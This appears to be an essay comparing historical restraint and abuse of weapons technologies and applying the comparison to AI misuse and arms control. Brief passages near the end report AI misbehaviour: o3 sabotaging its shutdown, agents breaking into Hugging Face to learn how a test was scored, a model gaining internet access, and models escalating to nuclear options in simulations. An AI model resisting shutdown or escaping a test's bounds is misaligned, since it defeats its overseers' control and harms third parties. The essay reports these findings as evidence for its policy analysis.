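| Environmental modification, 1977 | Low: rain needed suitable clouds | Good: ordinary bombs | Hardly: North Vietnam couldn't | No: vague thresholds | No: seeded rain looks natural | Few | Rainmaking had been, the rest never |
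| Human cloning, since 1998 | Low: few parents want it | Good: IVF, donors | No: the victim is a child | Yes: any cloned birth | Yes: a DNA test | Perhaps none | No |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Seemed high: might break the stalemate | Poor: shells had failed | Yes, after some months | Partly: canisters escaped it | Yes: visible clouds | Several industrial powers | No |
| City bombing, 1939–45 | Seemed high: might break morale | Poor: armies couldn't reach the cities | Britain and Germany yes, Poland hardly | No: targets stood among homes | Damage yes, intent no | Several air forces | Hardly in 1907, yes by 1923 |
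| Submarines, both world wars | High: could starve an island | Poor: Britain controlled the surface | Partly: armed ships, blockade | Yes, but hard to obey | Yes: survivors and radio | A few navies | Yes by 1936 |
| Spyware, since 2011 | High: reads a critic's whole phone | Poor: wiretaps reveal less | No: victims can only sue | No: customers define "terrorism" | No: built to stay hidden | Many: any state that can pay | Yes |

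Only the first two columns come close to separating the cases of restraint from the cases of abuse. The four technologies that people mostly left alone offered little that permitted alternatives didn't, while the four they abused did something better than any alternative could.

Banning a weapon before anyone had deployed it made little difference. Diplomats banned gas shells in 1899 and the bombardment of undefended towns in 1907, before armies had gas shells or many aircraft. Lamberth and Scharre count biological weapons among the preemptive bans that succeeded. That is fair for the 1925 ban on their use, but the 1972 ban came shortly after the United States had given up a working arsenal.

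### Gas against equals and against the defenceless

Japan offers the closest comparison. In the Second World War, its army used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops, who had none, but almost never against American troops, whose government could have retaliated with gas. The army and the weapon were the same, so the difference probably came from the enemy's ability to retaliate. Aerial bombing followed a similar pattern. According to *Most humane of all weapons*, European powers bombed colonial populations before the First World War.

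Fear of retaliation doesn't always prevent abuse. In 1915 Germany released chlorine against enemies that had industries of their own, and Britain took five months to reply with gas. By 1940 both sides had gas and masks ready. The threat of retaliation seems to deter attackers who expect it to come quickly and cancel their gains. But armies don't always abuse a defenceless enemy either. American troops held back from gassing Japanese soldiers in caves.

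A much larger set of cases supports the importance of retaliation. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) rates how each side treated its enemies in wars between states from 1900 to 1991, on matters such as prisoners, bombing and gas, using a four-level scale from full compliance to none. Counting each pair of enemies once in each direction, the two sides had the same rating in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. Some of these enemies would have complied anyway, so the figures don't show how often fear of retaliation restrained them.

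Morrow also found that the relative power of the two sides had little effect on compliance. This suggests that a side's general weakness matters less than its inability to reply in kind, such as China's lack of gas despite its enormous army.

### Cloning against embryo editing

Cloning and embryo editing would score almost the same. Both offer patients little and have good substitutes, and the child can't retaliate in either case. Yet He Jiankui edited embryos, while nobody is known to have cloned a baby.

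Human cloning and embryo editing differ in two of the seven factors. Far more people could edit an embryo than clone a human, and the rule against editing was less clear. The number of capable actors probably mattered more, since Panayiotis Zavos says he ignored the rule against cloning and still failed.

Embryo editing is also an exception to the pattern for substitutes, because the couples' safe alternative offered He Jiankui no fame.

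### Banning a weapon against regulating its use

States have tried both restricting landmines and banning them. A 1980 protocol restricted how armies could use them, and Scharre and Lamberth rate it unsuccessful. The 1997 treaty banned antipersonnel mines and did much better, at least until the recent withdrawals. The weapon was the same, so the simpler rule may explain part of the difference. But the Cold War had ended between the two agreements, and several governments that wanted to keep their mines, including those of the United States, Russia and China, never joined the ban.

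A total ban also makes violations easier to prove. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out that the rule protecting civilians forbids only intentional attacks, so an investigator looking at a bombed apartment block has to work out what the crew was aiming at.

After the First World War, people condemned both gas and submarines as barbaric, but only the attempts to ban gas succeeded, according to a paper summarized by Princeton SPIA, the university's school of public affairs. The paper attributes this to differences in wartime rhetoric and use, and to sustained campaigning about gas after the war. Military value explains the contrast at least as well. Armies could fight without gas, but a country with a weak surface fleet had no good way to cut off Britain's imports without submarines.

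Even a simple ban can fail when governments change their minds about what they need, as Russia's neighbours did about mines. Poland left the mine-ban treaty although it had dismantled its whole stock by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, suggests that mines may not add much to these countries' defences and that the governments mainly wanted to show their resolve. If so, governments may want a weapon back even when it is of little use on the battlefield.

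### Two factors missing from the table

Armies can't follow a rule that their weapons make almost impossible to obey. In *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, Wrage recalls that American bomber crews joked early in the Second World War that they could hit any city, so long as it was big enough. Crews today can hit a single window. Wrage compares 1939–45 with 1990–2004 and attributes air forces' better compliance with the norms now to precision weapons.

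That explanation is plausible, but the United States and its allies also fought much weaker enemies in the later period and had less reason to destroy cities. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. *Most humane of all weapons* argues that the norm came to reward careful targeting procedures rather than reductions in harm to civilians.

Restraint also depends on how many people can break a rule. Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, finds that compliance is worse where individuals have more scope for violations. Soldiers can't use gas until their commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. In Morrow's 2009 ranking of eight issues, chemical and biological weapons have the best record and the treatment of civilians has the worst. Conduct at sea ranks third and bombing fourth, higher than the two world wars would suggest, probably because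 he also counts many smaller wars.

Central control helps only if the people in control want to follow the rules. In Morrow's data, about a third of the cases where individual soldiers committed the violations fell into the two worst levels of compliance, compared with nearly three-fifths of the cases where the violations were state policy. Governments ordered the bombing of German cities and unrestricted submarine warfare.

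### How each factor fared

None of the seven factors is necessary for restraint, and none guarantees it.

| Factor | Restraint without it | Abuse despite it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little advantage | American troops didn't gas Japanese soldiers in caves | Armies kept using gas until 1918, though it decided little | Important, but easy to score with hindsight |
| Good substitutes | Iraq had no nuclear weapons but didn't use its biological ones in 1991 | He Jiankui edited embryos | Sorts the eight cases best |
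| Victims can retaliate | No nuclear state has used the bomb since 1945, even on enemies without it | Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities | Strong when the reply would be quick and in kind |
| Clear line | No army has openly adopted blinding lasers, despite the blurred line with dazzlers | Germany broke clear submarine rules within weeks of war | Helps if armies can obey it |
| Easy detection | Large-scale biological attacks stopped after 1945 without inspectors | American bombers burned Tokyo openly | Weak for use, stronger for secret stockpiles |
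| Few capable actors | Many states could make gas, but most don't use it | A few navies sank thousands of merchant ships | Weak, unless nobody is capable |
| Not yet in service | The United States destroyed a working biological arsenal | Armies fired gas shells that diplomats had banned in advance | Weak |

Detection has a mixed record because it affects building a technology and using it differently. The lack of inspectors probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to build a secret biological arsenal, but it didn't lead to large-scale biological attacks. Secrecy protects the use of spyware, so better detection might do more good there than it would for bombing.

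The evidence on clarity is thin. Morrow found that when both enemies had ratified a treaty, they responded about as strongly to disputed violations as to clear ones. But only ten of these cases involved a real legal dispute, and in all ten both sides mostly followed the rules.

### What eight cases can show

Substitutes match the outcomes exactly, but that could be chance. There are 70 ways to choose four cases out of eight, so a meaningless factor that scored four cases "good" and four "poor" at random would match the outcomes one time in 70. With seven such factors, assuming they are independent, the chance that at least one matches is

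1 − (69/70)^7

or about 10%. Someone who already knows the outcomes when scoring the cases will find a match much more easily.

Hindsight affects the scores for usefulness most. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with other weapons on eight dimensions using its author's judgement, says that chemical and biological weapons were easier to restrain because they had limited strategic value. A German general in April 1915 would probably have rated gas as much more useful, and a Soviet official in 1973 would probably have done the same for biological weapons.

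Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of those combinations. The factors also overlap, since a weapon with a good substitute offers little extra advantage almost by definition. If nobody has cloned a person because nobody can, cloning isn't a case of restraint, which leaves three cases of restraint and four of abuse.

The even split between restraint and abuse comes from choosing four cases of each, so it can't be used to estimate how often people abuse powerful technologies. The selection is also biased toward famous cases with clear outcomes.

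### A fairer test

A fair test would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to their outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe came fairly close with their 24 military technologies. They set rules for what counted as a weapon, applied them to five existing lists, and checked the result against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They also left out technologies such as semiconductors and railways. Nobody had seriously tried to limit these, so including them would have made the theory look better than it was.

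But they included only weapons that states had put into operational use. That works for a study of arms control agreements, but it would rule out most of the evidence for restraint, because a weapon that nobody built could never get onto the list. A better test could work like this:

1. Researchers compile the list from old documents, such as military research budgets, patent files and scientific forecasts from 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975. These would include many ideas that later came to nothing.
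2. One team rates how useful each technology seemed, using records of the time with names and later events removed.
3. Another team, which hasn't seen those ratings, records what people did with each technology in the 30 years after it became feasible.
4. Supporters of each view publish their predictions before anyone combines the two sets of ratings.

The first team should rate how useful each technology was to whoever made the decision, though AI Impacts found that hard to do for faster vaccines. Removing names also wouldn't hide the most famous weapons, because most historians would recognize chlorine at Ypres from almost any description, so obscure technologies would provide the least biased evidence.

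The second team could borrow some of Morrow's methods. He rated the quality of the evidence for each case and left out cases where a violation was impossible, such as breaches of naval law in a war fought only on land. His treatment of gas is less suitable. He assumed that every state could have made chemical or biological weapons, and he counted a side as fully compliant if specialist histories reported no use. This probably makes the ban look more effective than it was, because it credits governments with restraint when they may never have considered using gas. A fair test would count only occasions when someone had both the means and a reason to use the weapon.

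The list would also have to be much longer than 24. Suppose people abused 60% of the technologies that had no good substitute and 30% of those that had one. Researchers would need about 42 technologies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Maas has collected about 160 candidates for restraint, so finding enough cases looks possible, but reading the archives for 84 of them would take years.

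### How well the three views predicted the outcomes

The inevitability view was mostly right about what people would build. They built all of the eight technologies but cloning, at least as prototypes or in a weak form such as rainmaking. It was much less accurate about abuse, which became widespread in only four cases. It also can't explain why the Japanese army used gas on one enemy but not another, since gas was equally available both times.

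The restraint view can explain why poison gas became rare within a generation of the First World War, even though armies already knew how to use it. But it is little help in predicting which norms will last. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians, and Germany bombed Warsaw the next year.

Morrow's figures also suggest that moral feeling isn't enough to restrain governments. Democracies that hadn't ratified the relevant treaty had a worse record than any other group he compared, including non-democracies and democracies that had ratified it. This is partly because democracies carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns, and no treaty specifically on bombing was ever in force. Norms seem to work best when governments have formally accepted a rule and expect their enemies to keep it too.

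The usefulness view sorted the eight cases best, though partly because hindsight influenced the scores. In its simple form, it fails for embryo editing and does not easily explain why the Soviet Union never used an arsenal it had spent so much to build. Its supporters can improve it by counting retaliation as a drawback and by judging usefulness from the user's position. Both changes are reasonable, but they make the view harder to refute.

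Even the improved version doesn't easily explain a few cases in which a government had a useful weapon, faced an enemy who couldn't retaliate in kind, and still held back. The United States refrained from using gas in the Pacific and nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The gas case is better evidence for a moral norm, because American officials also doubted that nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam.

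## What the record implies for AI

People have already abused AI, so the minimal version of the claim holds. It is still unclear how much harm the abuse will do and which uses governments and companies can limit. The historical cases help more with the second question, but only for particular uses of AI.

### Abuse up to 2026

The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on misuse of its Claude models. In November 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty targets, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own and that about four of the intrusions succeeded.

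Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes more hacking operations of this kind, some by groups that apparently work for governments. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, according to CyberScoop. Chinese undergraduates ran another, which produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also lists attempts at state surveillance, weapons software and biological research.

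Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they organized the AI's work into a larger attack, and no longer for their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

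These figures are better evidence of what people attempt than of how much damage they do, because Anthropic can ban an account before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used, as Mishcon de Reya points out, and a careful attacker may choose a model that nobody monitors.

Fraud leaves a clearer record of harm. Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot and a service selling fake identities, both built with AI. For 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost to all reported internet crime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

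The true share is probably higher, because a victim who never learns that a voice was fake won't mention AI. Scammers use AI to clone voices and forge identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low. But some of these victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam, so the $893 million doesn't measure how much AI added to losses.

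Sexual deepfakes, or fake sexual images and videos of real people, are an even plainer abuse. Around the start of 2026, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to make people appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't check how many of the adults had consented. xAI restricted the feature in January after several governments objected.

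If AI counts as one technology, it already belongs at "used widely" on the scale of outcomes and confirms both the universal and the minimal versions of the claim. But this is little evidence about any particular use of AI, just as the military use of lasers in general is little evidence about blinding lasers.

### Does more capable AI mean more harm?

A more capable model doesn't automatically make its users more dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that biological work depends on skills people can learn only by practice. However, a trial of this size could miss a small benefit, and it didn't test trained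 biologists. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

Software flaws are a more ambiguous example. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase over 2025 to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

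The same share of twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited flaws, about 1,400 compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The share could still rise, because attackers may take months to exploit a flaw. But the figures are evidence against the fear that attackers would quickly turn most AI-discovered flaws into attacks. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and they can prevent harm by fixing them before attackers exploit them.

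### Four uses of AI

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a promise of "no AI" in war would be as unworkable as a promise of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. Nobody could have said whether "no industrialization" covered a civilian railway that might carry troops. Limits on particular weapons have sometimes worked, so the table scores four uses of AI on the same factors as the historical comparison. The scores are judgements, but hindsight can't distort them because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

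| | Autonomous weapons | AI deciding nuclear launches | AI mass surveillance | Training the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage to the user | High: they work when jamming cuts the radio link | Low: a faster decision, with a risk of fatal error | High: a government can watch everyone | Very high: military and commercial |
| Substitutes | Partial: remote-controlled drones | Good: human officers, missile submarines | Poor: human watchers cost too much | Poor: weaker or narrower models |
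| Could victims retaliate? | Yes, between armies | Yes | No: citizens can only sue or protest | Partly: rivals can race or sabotage |
| Clear line? | No: the difference is in the software | Yes for launch, no for advice | No: governments define the threat | Partly: a limit on computing power dates quickly |
| Easy to detect? | No | No | No | Data centres yes, research no |
| Capable actors | Many | Nine states | Many | A few companies and states |
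| Already in service? | Partly | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes |

Autonomous weapons resemble submarines and bombers more than blinding lasers. Since about 1980, ships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Both armies in Ukraine depend on small armed drones. Remote-controlled drones are a good substitute for autonomous ones only while their radio links work, so jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

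A ban on autonomous armed drones would be hard to verify, because they can look exactly like remote-controlled ones. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest limiting something visible instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Cold War treaties took this approach when they limited whole classes of missile, rather than only missiles with nuclear warheads. But armies would have to give up many more weapons than the ones that caused concern, and few would agree to that after the war in Ukraine.

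A narrower ban, covering only autonomous weapons designed to attack people, has better prospects. It would still let armies shoot down missiles and drones automatically, much as the ban on blinding lasers still let them use lasers to dazzle. Scharre and Lamberth think rules about a weapon's intended purpose survive new technology better than rules about technical details. But armies have a stronger incentive to automate attacks on soldiers than they ever had to blind them.

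A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons scores best, because an error could destroy the country that made it and missile submarines already allow a state to retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union did feel some temptation to automate launches. It built Perimeter to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, though the system reportedly kept human officers involved. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think a rival probably couldn't tell whether a state was keeping such a promise, so the promise would depend mainly on each state's own caution.

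The line is much less clear when AI only advises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect nuclear command to a network in which AI analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. An officer with a few minutes to act on an AI's summary may have little real control.

Fujimoto and Benz also summarize an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not remove it. Nothing real is at stake in a simulation, so these results are not a forecast of what would happen in a real crisis, but they are a reason to keep AI advice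 away from launch decisions.

Mass surveillance scores almost exactly like commercial spyware, and AI removes an old limit on it, the number of people it requires. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. A government with AI needs far fewer people to read everyone's messages, so it has fewer employees who might refuse or tell a journalist. The historical cases give more reason to expect wide abuse from this use of AI than from any other.

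Anthropic could stop the surveillance projects it found because the users depended on its service. A government that runs a freely available model on its own computers can't be stopped this way. Laws and independent courts are probably the best protection, but they are weakest in the countries where people need them most.

Training the most capable models isn't an abuse, but it makes new abuses possible. The expected advantage is enormous and the substitutes are poor, so the usefulness view predicts very little restraint. Limits on training are more feasible than that suggests, because it needs huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and it takes place in data centres that are hard to hide.

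### Restraint so far

States went from preparatory talks to a ban on blinding lasers in nine months. Talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention have lasted more than ten years. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they failed again in November 2026 to produce a mandate for negotiating a binding treaty.

The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few objections were enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

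The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support binding rules on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating them. These states could write a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it wouldn't bind the states most likely to build the weapons. Crootof's 2015 forecast that a successful ban was unlikely has held for eleven years, which is evidence for the usefulness view.

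Companies have also shown some restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Dodge and Hochberg report that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in discovering them was unclear.

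The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Later that month, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them. By November it was selling a successor. Anthropic's restriction therefore only delayed release, though the delay was useful if defenders fixed serious flaws in the meantime. The government's letter is better evidence that a state can stop a release quickly.

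OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has twice paused some of its work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It followed a research model gaining limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

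These pauses were real and probably cost a good deal of money. But eleven days is too short for a company to lose its position to rivals, and a company has selfish reasons to fix a leak in its own systems. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop, which some people had doubted, but not that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that cited this decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Von Neumann made much the same argument about states in 1955.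 Nixon gave up germ weapons unilaterally, but he could still rely on nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has no comparable substitute for its best models.

### What limits on AI could achieve

Scharre and Lamberth make a modest case for arms control, expecting limits on particular military uses of AI, and only after long effort. By their list, the leading powers held arms control talks in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, and many of the resulting rules failed in war. They also suggest controlling chips, but warn that cutting off a country's supply may push it to build its own.

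Maas, who has collected many cases of restraint, doubts that they transfer easily to AI. His essay in Verfassungsblog lists conditions that helped people give up technologies in the past: a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he thought AI mostly lacked these conditions. The lack of the second is an especially serious obstacle to restraint. Developers of nuclear-powered aircraft had nothing to sell until the aircraft was finished, but AI companies earn money from each model while they build the next one.

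Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks an international agreement to slow the development of AI that could escape human control might hold for a few years if it focused on chips and data centres. He doubts that it could last for decades.

His main reason is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with 1/*k* of a paused leader's computing power would catch up after

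8 × log₂(*k*) months

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. These estimates are uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would put the 27-month estimate between 17 and 47 months. A pause might slow this research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up.

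Inspecting data centres would also be easier than deciding when to let work resume. An international body would need to study a new model closely before approving it, and each country would fear that the inspectors were passing its methods to rivals. This is Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off again. Carlsmith thinks it could be a serious barrier, and he hasn't found a good solution.

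Carlsmith is more hopeful about governments' motives. He argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his stag hunt example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

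Whether waiting is rational then depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *v*, and extinction at 0, and that going slowly leads to something halfway between the first two. If the rival waits, racing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so waiting is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. A government that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too, unless it thinks the rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. But if the rival is racing, the government should race too.

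All this assumes that both governments believe the risk of extinction is large. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero will race regardless. Carlsmith also worries that a strong system of control could concentrate power dangerously, or that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He still wants governments to build the means to slow down, in case they need to.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any such agreement. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make the United States comply. They also think verification is impossible, because a model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

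The Soviet biological weapons programme strongly supports their first argument, since it grew under a treaty that the United States was keeping. The cheating did limited damage because America still had nuclear weapons. If the most capable AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, cheating on an AI treaty would be far more dangerous. Deterring it would also require better detection, but an AI treaty would be weakest at detecting secret research.

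The second argument is sound for an agreement about how people use a model, but weaker for one about training. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on controlling chips. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use similar methods to enforce a limit on large training runs. If smuggling makes that limit impossible to enforce, it weakens the export controls too. Slowing a rival is easier than catching every violation, but the scarcity of chips helps with both.

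Dodge and Hochberg also mention an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is extremely important, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to go as fast as possible.

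Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control, accept much of the criticism about verification. Inspectors could tell banned missiles from permitted ones with neutron detectors, but nobody has a comparable instrument that shows what an AI system will do. They suggest that countries could start with confidence-building measures that don't require anyone to give anything up, such as telling each other about their military AI research.

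In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on protecting society from AI than on restricting it. They expect AI to transform society but think that people and organizations will adapt slowly, which leaves time to prepare. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Against the abuses already under way, resilience could mean that banks don't accept a familiar voice as proof of identity and that companies fix software flaws quickly.

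Resilience and restraint can also support each other. Gas masks made gas less useful, and so easier for armies to give up. Better software security could do the same for AI hacking. It is harder to think of a similar defense for citizens whose government uses AI to watch them.

### Harm that nobody ordered

The comparison with earlier weapons covers deliberate abuse but leaves out harm that no person chose. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can cause such harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

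The sinking of the Athenia and the accident at Sverdlovsk are partial precedents for harm that no government ordered. Rules that any soldier can break have a poorer record, which is also a warning for anyone who lets thousands of AI agents act freely.

Fear of retaliation and public disgust restrain people, but a threat against an AI agent may have no effect, and a treaty can bind only the people who build and use it. Preventing harm by AI agents depends more on testing, containment and the ability to shut systems down, as with a dangerous laboratory.

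Agents may also fail together, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A thousand copies may behave like states that keep or drop a norm together. Trouble would then be less likely in a given year than if they failed independently, but many copies would cause it at once.

Whether this danger makes restraint more likely depends on what developers believe. An AI system that its owner can't control is less useful as a weapon, for the same reason that contagious germs are.
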